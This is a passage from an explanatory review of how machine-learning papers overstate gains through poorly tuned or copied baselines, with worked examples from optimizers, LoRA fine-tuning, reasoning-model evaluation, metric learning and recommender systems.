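### A dispute over whether the speed-up lasts

The decline to 1.1 is less certain than the weakness of the old baselines. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speed-up of about 1.4 across models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers derived how each optimizer's learning rate should change as the model grows. When they left out this correction, the speed-up quickly disappeared.

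Small errors in the settings matter because loss falls very slowly as computing grows. Qiu and colleagues start from the approximation that loss L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computing and α can be as low as 0.05. A small relative change in loss then corresponds to a change 1/α times as large in computing:

change in C / C = −(1/α) × (change in L / L)

With α = 0.05, a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 percent difference in compute. If a poor learning rate raises Muon's loss by 2 percent in a re-test, that could erase its entire advantage over AdamW.

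Wen and colleagues could have made such an error at their largest size. They checked their extrapolated settings by running a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and those settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. If the extrapolation worked less well for Muon, they would have underrated Muon at the size where its speed-up seemed to fade. Qiu and colleagues suspect that poor settings for the larger models explain most of the conflicting results, but the experiments also differ in other ways, which they say makes the results hard to reconcile fully.

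Neutral comparisons can also disagree about which optimizer is best. Semenov and colleagues ranked Mars, a modified AdamW, above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. In their most thoroughly tuned runs, Semenov and colleagues used at most 0.1 million tokens per batch, and Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Mars works partly by averaging out noise, and small batches are noisier. Both teams and the organisers of the AlgoPerf optimizer competition agree that some alternatives beat AdamW. A 1.1- to 1.4-fold gain has therefore persisted after retuning, but it is unclear how much of it remains in the largest models.

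### Fine-tuning methods that share a learning rate

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further to suit it to a particular job. Adjusting every parameter of a large model is expensive, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each matrix W of the model and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

output = Wx + γBAx

Here x is the input and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many as W holds.

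Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA, often claiming large gains. PiSSA starts A and B from the most important components of W, and its inventors reported an improvement of around 10 percent on school mathematics problems. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked how 64 papers on such variants had chosen their settings. Forty-six used a single fixed learning rate, and only one varied all three main hyperparameters (learning rate, batch size and rank).

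They then tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and nine variants. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the ten methods' best scores were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. With four popular variants on larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, the spread was at most 1.81 points at the rank they used for the main comparison.

Their results for Gemma-3-1B, another small model, show how a fixed learning rate can produce a winner. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved with a batch size of 64, averaged over three runs:

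| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.00036 | 0.00063 | 0.0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.1 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 19.8 |
| PiSSA | 13.7 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 19.1 | 15.5 |
| PiSSA's lead | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | −1.4 | −4.3 |

A researcher who used a learning rate of 0.0002 for both methods would report a 3.1-point gain for PiSSA, while one who used 0.0011 would report a 4.3-point loss. With the best rate for each method, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs. A rate that happens to suit the new method has the same effect as tuning it, even if the researcher tried no more settings for that method than for the other.

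The best learning rates differ because the methods start training where the loss has different curvature. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is a parabola with curvature λ. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the lowest point by (1 − ηλ). The best rate is then 1/λ, which reaches the lowest point in one step, and any rate above 2/λ makes the distance grow. Ten times the curvature therefore requires a tenth of the learning rate. Real models have millions of dimensions and their curvature changes during training, but the prediction roughly held for Qwen3-0.6B. Lee and colleagues measured about ten times as much curvature for PiSSA as for LoRA at the start of training, and PiSSA's best learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's.

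Some smaller gains remained after tuning. DoRA, which learns the size and direction of changes separately, beat LoRA by up to 1.1 points on mathematics at a rank of 8. PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.7 points at low ranks and led by 0.3 at the highest. Lee and colleagues also point to LoRA-One, which they did not test. Its inventors had searched learning rates thoroughly and still reported a gain of about 2 percent. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compared variants across learning rates on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. LoRA's average score rose from 55.2 at the lowest learning rate to a peak of 79.7. Only RaSA peaked significantly higher, at 81.4. Gains of one or two points are far below many of the original claims, but the studies used different models and tasks, so we cannot calculate the inventors' advantage exactly.

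### Reasoning models and small mathematics tests

Many papers since 2025 have proposed ways to make language models better at multi-step problems. Some use reinforcement learning, usually with a reward for each correct final answer. Others use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. Inventors usually compare the trained model with a baseline, the model they started from.

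The usual tests are small. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a new random seed can change the score without any retraining. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8.

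They then re-tested published models with the same harness (the software that prompts a model and scores its answers) and tuned the sampling settings for each. The table gives some of the results as percentages of problems solved, averaged over ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH-500:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
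| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (starting model) | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The inventors of the three Open-RS models reported that reinforcement learning produced gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests, but the re-test found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR also used reinforcement learning on the same starting model, and its gains of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025 held up in the re-test. OpenThinker, which used supervised fine-tuning, gained more than 18 points on each.

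Hochlehnert and colleagues sometimes understate the case for the methods that survived re-testing. They compare the new models' average scores with the spread of single runs of R1-Distill, and conclude that the improvements lie within that spread. But an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. Based on their standard deviations, DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 is roughly three times its standard error across seeds, which is about 2.6 points. They also overstate the case when they write that Open Reasoner Zero, another reinforcement learning model, beat Qwen's instruction-tuned model on every test. In their own results, it scored lower on one test, Minerva, with 31.6 against 34.9.

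### Baselines taken from other people's tests

An understated starting score can make almost any training look useful. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for rewarding correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* put the untrained model's score at about 49 percent, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured it at 64.3 percent. If the trained model's score is right, the higher starting score reduces the gain from random rewards to about 6 points.

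That condition may not hold. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not re-run the trained models, so they had an independent score for the baseline but none for the new method. A better harness might raise both scores by 15 points and leave the gain unchanged. Some gain from reinforcement learning does remain when one team measures both models. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored Oat-Zero, which starts from the same Qwen model, at 79.4 percent, 15 points above the untrained model. The two critiques also share an author, Prabhu, and the first supplied many of the baseline scores for the second. The case against *Spurious Rewards* is therefore that its evidence is too weak to show how large the gain is. *Mirage or Method?* likewise describes it as unclear under what conditions such surprising results hold.

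### A programming error in the baseline

The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Several teams had proposed mixing the two, and reported better results than supervised fine-tuning alone or the standard sequence. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found why these comparisons understated a baseline's performance.

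Many of their baselines depended on DeepSpeed, a common training library. DeepSpeed saves memory by splitting each batch of examples into parts, and it should add up the gradients from all the parts before updating the model. From September 2024, a bug in one configuration let only the first part's gradient reach the optimizer. A second bug, in a program called OpenRLHF, gave each part of a batch equal weight regardless of how many words it contained.

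Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and then together. With both bugs present, supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3 percent on six tests. Fixing only the first raised the average to 53.4, fixing only the second raised it to 49.1, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. A separate program without either bug reached 53.8, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct.

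The DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baseline's scores, because the new methods ran on other software. It affected several papers because later teams had copied the first team's setup or its baseline scores. Their agreement that mixing worked better was therefore much weaker evidence than the same result from independent papers would have been. Boulesteix and Eugster's account of how inventors treat a competitor's poor result fits this case well, since nobody had a reason to look for a bug when the older method scored poorly.

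SRFT, one of the new methods, was instead compared with a supervised fine-tuning baseline that had poor settings. Its inventors trained the baseline with a learning rate one-tenth of the other teams' and a batch twice as large. They reported 49.7 percent for supervised fine-tuning and 55.9 for SRFT, a lead of 6.2 points. When Limozin and colleagues re-ran the baseline, it scored 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with the other teams' settings. The second score reduces SRFT's lead over supervised fine-tuning alone to 2.1 points.

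The standard sequence did better still, averaging 57.0 percent on six mathematics tests, against a published 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the mixed methods. A shortened version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 also beat every mixed method, with less computing. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with much less mathematics in its original training, the sequence scored 43.7 and the best mixed method scored 21.5. Limozin and colleagues think that supervised fine-tuning matters more there because a model that solves almost no problems at first gets almost no rewards to learn from.

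The re-test was more thorough for the baseline than for the new methods. Limozin and colleagues trained the standard sequence with three seeds. They re-implemented only two of the five mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each, and took the remaining scores from the original papers. Their version of LUFFY scored 46.3, against 50.1 in its inventors' paper. The inventors may have overrated LUFFY, or Limozin and colleagues may have mishandled it, but the standard sequence scored higher than both figures. SRFT kept its lead on three tests of science and general knowledge, averaging 62.5 against the standard sequence's 59.9.

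## Changing several things at once and choosing on the test set: evidence from metric learning

Metric learning trains a program to measure how similar two things are. Image search, for example, can use such a program to find pictures of the same species as a bird someone has photographed. By 2019 researchers had proposed many ways to train these programs, and their papers often reported more than twice the accuracy of methods from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, examined how inventors had made these comparisons and then ran them again. They found that inventors had not only tuned the baseline poorly but also changed other parts of the program along with the method, and used the test set to choose which results to report.

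### Image search and two losses from 2006

The program is a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like a position on a map. Training should put pictures of the same class close together, so that a search can return the pictures nearest to the query. The test uses classes absent from training, such as new species of bird, so the network can't succeed by memorising the training classes.

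Most of the new methods were losses, and two older losses served as baselines. The contrastive loss uses the distance d_p between two pictures of the same class and the distance d_n between two pictures of different classes:

contrastive loss = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

The plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. Training therefore pulls a same-class pair together if it is further apart than m_pos, and pushes a different-class pair apart if it is closer than m_neg.

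The triplet loss starts from one picture, the anchor. It compares the anchor's distance to a picture of the same class, d_ap, with its distance to a picture of another class, d_an:

triplet loss = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The loss is zero once the wrong picture is further away than the right one by at least the margin m. With m = 0.1, if the right picture is at distance 0.50, a wrong picture at 0.55 gives a loss of 0.05, and one at 0.70 gives a loss of zero. Many triplets already meet this condition, so the network learns nothing from them. Researchers therefore also devised rules for picking useful triplets, which they call mining.

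Three collections of photographs are standard: CUB200 (200 species of bird), Cars196 (196 models of car) and Stanford Online Products (22,634 products). Researchers usually train on the first half of the classes and test on the second. The main score is Precision@1 (also called Recall@1 in this field), the percentage of test pictures whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

Musgrave and colleagues thought the usual scores were part of the problem. Precision@1 gives full marks to a search whose first result is right and whose next nine are wrong. Normalized mutual information, which measures how well clusters of embeddings match the true classes, gave 81.2 out of 100 on the products to a network with random numbers and no training at all. They preferred a score called MAP@R. If a query has R correct matches in the collection, the score looks at the R nearest pictures:

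MAP@R = (1/R) × sum over i from 1 to R of P(i)

If result i is correct, P(i) is the share of the first i results that are correct. Otherwise, P(i) is zero. With R = 10 and correct results only in first and tenth place, the score is (1 + 2/10)/10, or 12 percent, while Precision@1 is 100 percent.

### A new loss with a stronger network

Researchers in this field start from a network that has already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its embeddings are useful before any metric learning, and some networks start well ahead of others. Musgrave and colleagues measured the Recall@1 of three common ones:

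| Network before metric learning | CUB200 | Cars196 | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 41.1 | 33.9 | 45.2 |
| ResNet50 | 48.7 | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| BN-Inception | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |

A widely cited 2017 paper tested its new method, the margin loss, with ResNet50 and compared it with methods that had used GoogleNet, which gave it a head start of 7.6 points on CUB200. The online supplement to *A Metric Learning Reality Check* lists seven papers from 2017 to 2019 that used a stronger network for their own method than competing methods had used, without disclosing the difference. One of them introduced the FastAP loss and tested it with ResNet50, but only one of the 11 competing methods in its table of results on product images used the same network.

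If the effects of the changes simply add up, the claimed gain is:

claimed gain = effect of loss + effect of network + effect of embedding size + effect of image preparation

The comparison measures only the combined effect of all the changes. An inventor who attributes the whole gain to the new loss function may therefore report a large improvement even if the loss contributes nothing.

The head start is only a rough guide to how much of the gain comes from the network, because training can narrow the gap between networks. The size of the head start also depends on how the researcher measures it. Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, found that ResNet50 started slightly behind GoogleNet on CUB200, at 43.8 against 45.4. They describe the usual embedding as 128 numbers for ResNet50 and 512 for GoogleNet,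 which may explain why their result differs from that of Musgrave and colleagues, who reduced every network's output to 512.

Embedding size often changed too. The 2017 paper used 128 numbers per picture, while four of the seven methods it was compared with on CUB200, and four of the five on Cars196, used 64. A longer embedding can hold more information and generally scores higher.

Image preparation was harder for a reader to check. Most papers described resizing each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and cropping a 227-pixel square at random. But the code for four of them varied the crop's size and shape as well as its position, which gives the network more varied examples and reduces memorising. Roth and colleagues found that this generally produced better results than the simpler cropping.

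Other helpful details appeared only in the code. The code for the MultiSimilarity loss (2019) froze the layers of the pretrained network that rescale its internal values. This added 2 points on CUB200, according to a comment in the code, but the paper does not mention it. Someone who reimplemented the method from the paper alone would have scored lower without knowing why.

### Choosing on the test set

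Most of these papers had no validation set. The inventors measured the test score at regular intervals during training and reported the highest one. Some trained for a fixed time instead, but still used the test score to tune their hyperparameters.

As with lucky seeds, the best of ten equally good saved versions of a network will score about 1.54 standard deviations above their average. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, picking the best version adds about 0.8 points. The actual increase would be smaller, because versions saved close together in training tend to have similar scores. Choosing the hyperparameters the same way would raise the score further.

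Test-set selection raises the claimed gain only if it inflates the new method's score more than the baseline's. The inflation largely cancels if the inventor picks the best of ten versions of each, but not if the inventor picks from hundreds of runs of the new method and copies the baseline's score from an older paper. Improvements in this literature were often only a few points, and the papers listed in the supplement gave no confidence intervals, so readers couldn't tell which improvements were larger than this error.

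Some later inventors accepted the criticism but still used the standard procedure. In *Deep Relational Metric Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) kept it so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. They conceded in their supplement that, without a validation set, their conclusions were open to question, and they added experiments on CUB200 and Cars196 under the stricter rules.

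### A baseline that scored worse than no training

Papers from 2016 to 2019 reported very poor results for the contrastive loss. Five of them reported a Precision@1 of 26.4 on CUB200, and three others reported 27.2. GoogleNet scores 41.1 on that dataset before any metric learning, so these figures imply that training with the contrastive loss made the network much worse.

Musgrave and colleagues apparently traced some of the low numbers to a 2016 paper that introduced a different loss. That paper's code used only N/2 pairs for the contrastive loss and N/3 triplets for the triplet loss from each batch of N images. A batch of 32 images contains 496 pairs, of which the code would have used 16, or 3 percent. If the batch has eight classes with four images each, it contains 2,688 possible triplets, of which the code would have used 10.

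The 2016 program also set the triplet margin to 1, whereas the best value is usually about 0.1. In the re-test, every embedding has length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. A margin of 1 then requires the wrong picture to be further away than the right one by half the maximum distance.

Most later inventors cited the low scores instead of running the baselines themselves. When one team did run the contrastive loss, for a 2019 method called HORDE, it got 55.0 on CUB200, more than twice the copied figure. The agreement among the other papers was weak evidence because they had copied their scores, just as several teams working on mixed training methods for reasoning models had reused one faulty baseline.

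Comparing a stronger network with a weak baseline could produce large gains without any new method. Before metric learning, BN-Inception scores 51.1 on CUB200, 94 percent above the copied contrastive score. On Cars196 it scores 46.9, 116 percent above the copied score of 21.7. Many papers claimed relative gains of more than 100 percent over the contrastive loss and nearly 50 percent over the triplet loss.

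### The re-test

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, one of them a second time with its inventors' mining rule. All 14 methods used BN-Inception, batches of 32 images, the same optimizer and the same image preparation. An automatic tuner ran 50 rounds of trials for each loss on each data set.

"A Metric Learning Reality Check" kept the test classes out of the tuning. In each round of the hyperparameter search, it divided the training classes into four groups and used each group once for validation, training on the other three. The search trained 8,400 networks. The paper then made 10 final runs with the best hyperparameters and averaged the test scores.

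Each final run produced four networks with 128-number embeddings. Joining the four embeddings gave one of 512 numbers. The table shows the Precision@1 of the joined embeddings for some of the losses, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about half a point or less either way:

| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
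| Margin | 2017 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| MultiSimilarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

The contrastive loss scored highest of all 14 entries on CUB200. CosFace scored highest on Cars196, 3.7 points above the contrastive loss, and ArcFace scored highest on the products data set, 3.1 points above it. CosFace and ArcFace were designed for face recognition, and metric learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons. Excluding FastAP, the 11 newer entries averaged 2.0 points below the contrastive loss on CUB200 and 1.4 points above it on each of the other two data sets.

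The paper's abstract calls the improvements over time "marginal at best", which is a little too harsh. On Cars196, CosFace cut the share of failed searches by a fifth, from 18.2 to 14.5 percent. Picking the best newer loss after seeing the test scores is itself a mild form of choosing on the test set, but the variation between runs is far too small to explain the 3.7-point gap. When the four networks were scored separately, the gap was larger, at 4.9 points. Still, the best new loss gave a relative gain of only 5 to 7 percent, far smaller than the 100 percent that inventors had claimed.

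An exact inventor advantage is harder to calculate. A single network trained with the contrastive loss scored 59.7 on CUB200 in the re-test, 33 points above the copied score, but some of that rise came from replacing GoogleNet with BN-Inception. The re-test also corrected all the faults at once, so it shows their combined effect but not how much came from the networks, the test-set selection or the copied baselines.

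### How a neutral setup can handicap a method

Using the same network, optimizer and batch size for every loss removes the bundled changes, but those settings may suit some losses better than others. In their supplement, Musgrave and colleagues argued that no theory predicted which losses would benefit from changing most of these settings, and that guessing would have made the search too large. They accepted that batch size was an exception, since a larger batch contains many more pairs and triplets, which should help losses that compare pictures with each other.

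FastAP was last on CUB200 in the main re-test. This loss ranks the other pictures in the batch by their distance from each query picture, and training moves those of the same class toward the top. In a batch of 32 with four pictures per class, only three of the 31 ranked pictures are of the query's class. When the team repeated the CUB200 experiment with batches of 256, most results hardly changed, but FastAP improved greatly and performed about as well as the others.

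The neutral setup had lowered N_ind, so a reader who saw only the small-batch result would conclude that FastAP's inventors had overrated it. Musgrave and colleagues reported the large-batch experiment only for CUB200, so FastAP's low scores on the other two data sets are still hard to interpret. They also excluded FastAP as an outlier when they averaged the newer losses' gains over the old ones, which made the newer losses look slightly better.

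The choice of pictures for each batch can also be part of a method. *Deep Metric Learning to Rank* (2019), which introduced FastAP, compares two ways of filling a batch, one of which starts by choosing two product categories. The re-test instead filled every FastAP batch with four pictures from each of eight random classes.

The margin loss probably suffered more from this kind of simplification. Its inventors proposed it together with a mining rule that chooses non-matching pictures at a wide range of distances from the anchor. The re-test used the loss without this rule, and the loss had the lowest score of all on the products. When Roth and colleagues tested the loss with the rule, it was among the best.

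Their results also help to separate the loss from the mining rule. The table gives the average Recall@1 over five runs, with the same network throughout:

| Loss and mining rule | CUB200 | Cars196 | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet, random | 58.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Triplet, rule from the 2017 paper | 62.9 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| Margin, rule from the 2017 paper | 63.1 | 79.9 | 78.4 |

On the products data set, changing the mining rule raised the triplet loss's score by 9.5 points, and changing the loss as well added only 1.0. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would credit the margin loss with both gains. The margin loss was not tested with random mining, so the split could depend partly on the order of the changes, but the same pattern appears on all three data sets. The 2017 paper's mining rule was therefore a valuable idea that a re-test of losses alone would miss.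 Musgrave and colleagues may also have underrated the old triplet loss, because they tested it without this rule.

### What other comparisons found

Roth and colleagues compared 14 losses and likewise found much smaller differences than earlier papers had reported. Their results were less favourable to the contrastive loss, which trailed the margin loss by 1.6 points on CUB200 and 5.2 on the products. Their tuning may explain part of this. They searched a few values around those in the original papers and set the contrastive loss's outer margin, m_neg, to 1. Musgrave and colleagues searched for longer and settled on values between 0.38 and 0.54, although the best value could differ with another network and mining rule.

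Roth and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, a change to the training that raised the score of one version of the margin loss from 77.7 to 82.4 on Cars196, but only from 77.4 to 77.6 on the products dataset. Their study is therefore not fully neutral by Boulesteix and Eugster's standard, though they had no obvious reason to favour one older loss over another.

*All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (Berton, Musgrave and Masone, 2025) is a larger comparison that used a much newer pretrained network, DINOv2. It tried 34 losses in preliminary experiments and kept the 12 that performed best, including both losses from 2006. The study shares an author with the 2020 re-test, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

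Batch size again affected which losses did best. CosFace and ArcFace are classification losses, which use an extra layer during training to assign each picture to a class, so they depend less on batch size. Berton and colleagues found that these losses worked well with small batches, but losses that compare pictures with each other overtook them at a batch size of about 256 to 512. Part of the lead that CosFace and ArcFace had in 2020 may therefore have come from using batches of 32. The losses that benefited from larger batches also include newer ones such as MultiSimilarity, so the 2006 contrastive loss would not necessarily have won with them.

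A single learning rate can also put classification losses at a disadvantage. In the 2025 experiments, the best rate was about 0.000001 for the network and about 1 for the extra layer. Using the lower rate for both often reduced MAP@R by more than 10 percent. Musgrave and colleagues avoided this problem in 2020 by tuning the extra layer's rate separately.

On CUB200 and Cars196, Berton and colleagues found that the choice of loss made little difference and the results were noisy. DINOv2 did about as well on CUB200 before metric learning as after it. An inventor who tested a new loss there with DINOv2 and took the baseline from an older paper could report a large gain, almost all of it due to the pretrained network.

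## Choosing and running weak baselines: evidence from recommender systems

Inventors of metric learning losses included the 2006 losses in their papers, although many copied poor scores for them. Inventors of recommender systems, which suggest films, songs and products, often left out the strongest older methods. When they included an older method, they often ran it badly, even in papers that followed the usual rules for careful experiments.

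### How a recommender works

The data are usually a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A filled entry records that the user bought, watched or rated the item, but most entries are blank. In top-n recommendation, the program ranks the items a user has not yet tried and shows the first n, often 5 or 10.

To test a recommender system, researchers hide some of each user's choices and check whether the system recommends them. When they hide one item per user, they can report the hit rate at 5, which is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the first five recommendations. Some tests rank the hidden item against only 50 or 100 others, which makes a hit much easier than ranking it against the full catalogue would. When researchers hide several items per user, they can report recall at 20, which is the share of those items that appear in the first 20 recommendations.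 A third score, NDCG, gives more credit to hidden items near the top of the list.

The simplest method recommends the most popular items to everyone. Nearest-neighbour methods, which date from the 1990s, make the list personal. The item-based version measures how similar two items are by how many users chose both:

similarity of i and j = users of both / (√(users of i) × √(users of j) + h)

Suppose 400 people watched one film, 900 watched another, and 300 watched both. With h = 0, the similarity is 300/(20 × 30) = 0.5. Two films whose only viewer was the same person would have a similarity of 1, even though that is almost no evidence. Setting h to 10 lowers the first pair's similarity only slightly, to 0.49, but lowers the second's to 0.09. The program then recommends the films most similar to those the user has already watched. The user-based version looks for similar users instead.

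Graph methods follow chains from a user to an item she chose, then to another user who chose that item, then to something else that user chose. They rank an item highly if many chains reach it. One of these methods, RP3β, also divides each item's score by the item's popularity raised to a power β, so that the most popular items do not fill every list.

Matrix factorization describes every user and every item by a short list of numbers learned from the data. To predict a rating, it combines them as follows:

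predicted rating = overall average + user's offset + item's offset + sum of (user's number × item's number)

The offsets account for users who rate generously and films that are well liked. If one position in the lists comes to represent action scenes, a user's value of 0.8 and a film's value of 0.5 at that position add 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 stars to the predicted rating. The length of the lists, called the embedding size, is a hyperparameter. Neural recommenders replace these simple calculations with networks of many layers, which can represent more complicated patterns but take much longer to train.

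### How a weak baseline spreads

Suppose the best old method scores 80 on some test. An inventor compares a new neural method, which scores 74, with a weaker old method that scores 70. A second inventor beats the first neural method with 76, and a third beats the second with 78. Anyone who repeats these comparisons will confirm all three gains, so the inventor advantage in each paper is zero. But the newest method still scores 2 points below the best old method, which none of the inventors included in their comparisons.

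Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found real chains of this kind. CDL, a neural method from 2015, served as a baseline for CVAE, from 2017. Both use the content of items as well as users' choices. The table gives their recall on CiteULike-a, a collection of research papers that users had saved, beside a nearest-neighbour method that also uses content. The re-testers ran the simple method once for each comparison, which gave two slightly different scores:

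| Method | Recall at 50 | Recall at 300 |
|---|---|---|
| CDL (2015) | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| CVAE (2017) | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Nearest neighbours with content | 18.4–19.5% | 44.9–46.2% |

CVAE beat CDL in every test, so it was a real improvement on its inventors' baseline. But simple methods of the same type as the one in the table beat both CVAE and CDL on three of the four data sets. The exception was a very sparse data set, with only one choice per user to train on.

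Neural Collaborative Filtering, from 2017, had a much wider influence. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) mapped which baselines each method had been compared with, and found that most later neural methods used this one. It was not a strong baseline. On data from Pinterest, two of the simple methods beat its best version, NeuMF, on every measure. On MovieLens 1M, a set of a million film ratings, NeuMF's hit rate at 5 was 54.9 percent, well above the 49.2 percent of the best nearest-neighbour or graph method, but SLIM, a linear method from 2011, reached 55.9 percent. A new method could therefore beat NeuMF on either data set and still be worse than an older method.

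The older graph methods were strong and had appeared in leading venues, but few people cited them and inventors seldom used them as baselines. A long list of recent methods can also make a comparison look thorough. Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, remark that reviewers would probably not object to a comparison with seven recent neural methods and no others.

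### Re-testing the neural methods

To avoid singling out weak papers, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues collected every long paper from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed a neural method for top-n recommendation. They found 18. For 7 of these, they obtained working code and at least one of the original data sets, after writing to the inventors and waiting 30 days where necessary. They then repeated each experiment using the paper's data and scoring, and added simple baselines they had tuned. Six of the seven neural methods often performed worse than the simple baselines.

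The longer study of 2021 covered 26 papers, of which the team could test 12. Nearest-neighbour and similar methods alone beat 8 of the 12. When the team added matrix factorization and linear methods, 11 of the 12 lost to an older type of method. The exception, Mult-VAE, was clearly better on only one of the two data sets where the team could reproduce its results. The team fitted 41,000 models in total, including those used for tuning.

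The 2019 results for Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), a method from 2018, show what "often beaten" meant in practice. CMN's inventors had reported that it beat every baseline on three data sets. One of those baselines was an item-based nearest-neighbour method, but without the correction h. The table gives hit rates at 5 from the re-test, in percent:

| Method | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
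|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 18.0 | 16.7 | 54.3 |
| User-based neighbours | 82.1 | 68.9 | 35.1 |
| Item-based neighbours | 81.2 | 69.7 | 38.2 |
| RP3β | 82.3 | 70.2 | 35.1 |
| CMN | 80.7 | 68.7 | 42.0 |

On CiteULike-a and Pinterest, CMN scores about 1.5 points below RP3β. The published table has no margins of error, and the gap on CiteULike-a shrinks to 0.3 points at a list length of 10. These results are good evidence that CMN had no useful lead on these datasets, but weaker evidence that it was worse.

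On Epinions, a product review site, CMN beat every personalised baseline by at least 3.7 points, but recommending the same popular items to everyone beat CMN by 12 points. CMN's inventors had not included that baseline. A few popular items accounted for a much larger share of choices on Epinions than on CiteULike-a, and the items CMN recommended were 8 to 25 percent more popular than those from the personalised baselines. CMN may therefore have beaten those baselines more by favouring popular items than by learning each user's taste.

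No single old method would have exposed every weak result. MCRec, a neural method for recommending films, had a precision of 30.8 percent in its list of ten, so about three of the ten films were correct. Item-based neighbours reached 33.3 percent, but RP3β, the best method on two data sets in the CMN re-test, reached only 23.6 percent. An inventor who had carefully tuned RP3β as the only baseline would have reported a large gain for MCRec. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022) notes that evaluations by people who did not invent the methods often find no clear winner across data sets. A re-test that adds five old methods and checks whether any of them wins also somewhat favours the old methods, because it gives them several chances.

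### Were the re-tests fair to the new methods?

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned each baseline with 35 trials in their 2019 study and 50 in the longer one, but ran the neural methods with their inventors' published settings. This looks like the unequal tuning that re-testers had found in other fields, except that it favours the old methods.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues replied that the inventors had already reported the best settings for each data set, and that the re-test used the same data, code and scoring. The neural methods had therefore already been tuned, but most papers did not say how long the search for settings was. The reply therefore does not establish that the neural methods and the baselines were given equal amounts of tuning. The team acknowledged that it had left re-tuning the neural methods for later work.

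The re-testers did tune one new method again, SpectralCF, from 2018. On the training and test split of MovieLens 1M that its inventors had shared, SpectralCF beat the best baseline's recall at 20 by 50 percent. The paper described a random split, but the shared test set contained far more popular items than random sampling would have produced. When the re-testers split the data at random and searched for new settings, SpectralCF's recall fell to 18.4 percent, just below the 18.5 percent achieved by recommending the most popular items and far below RP3β's 29.1 percent.

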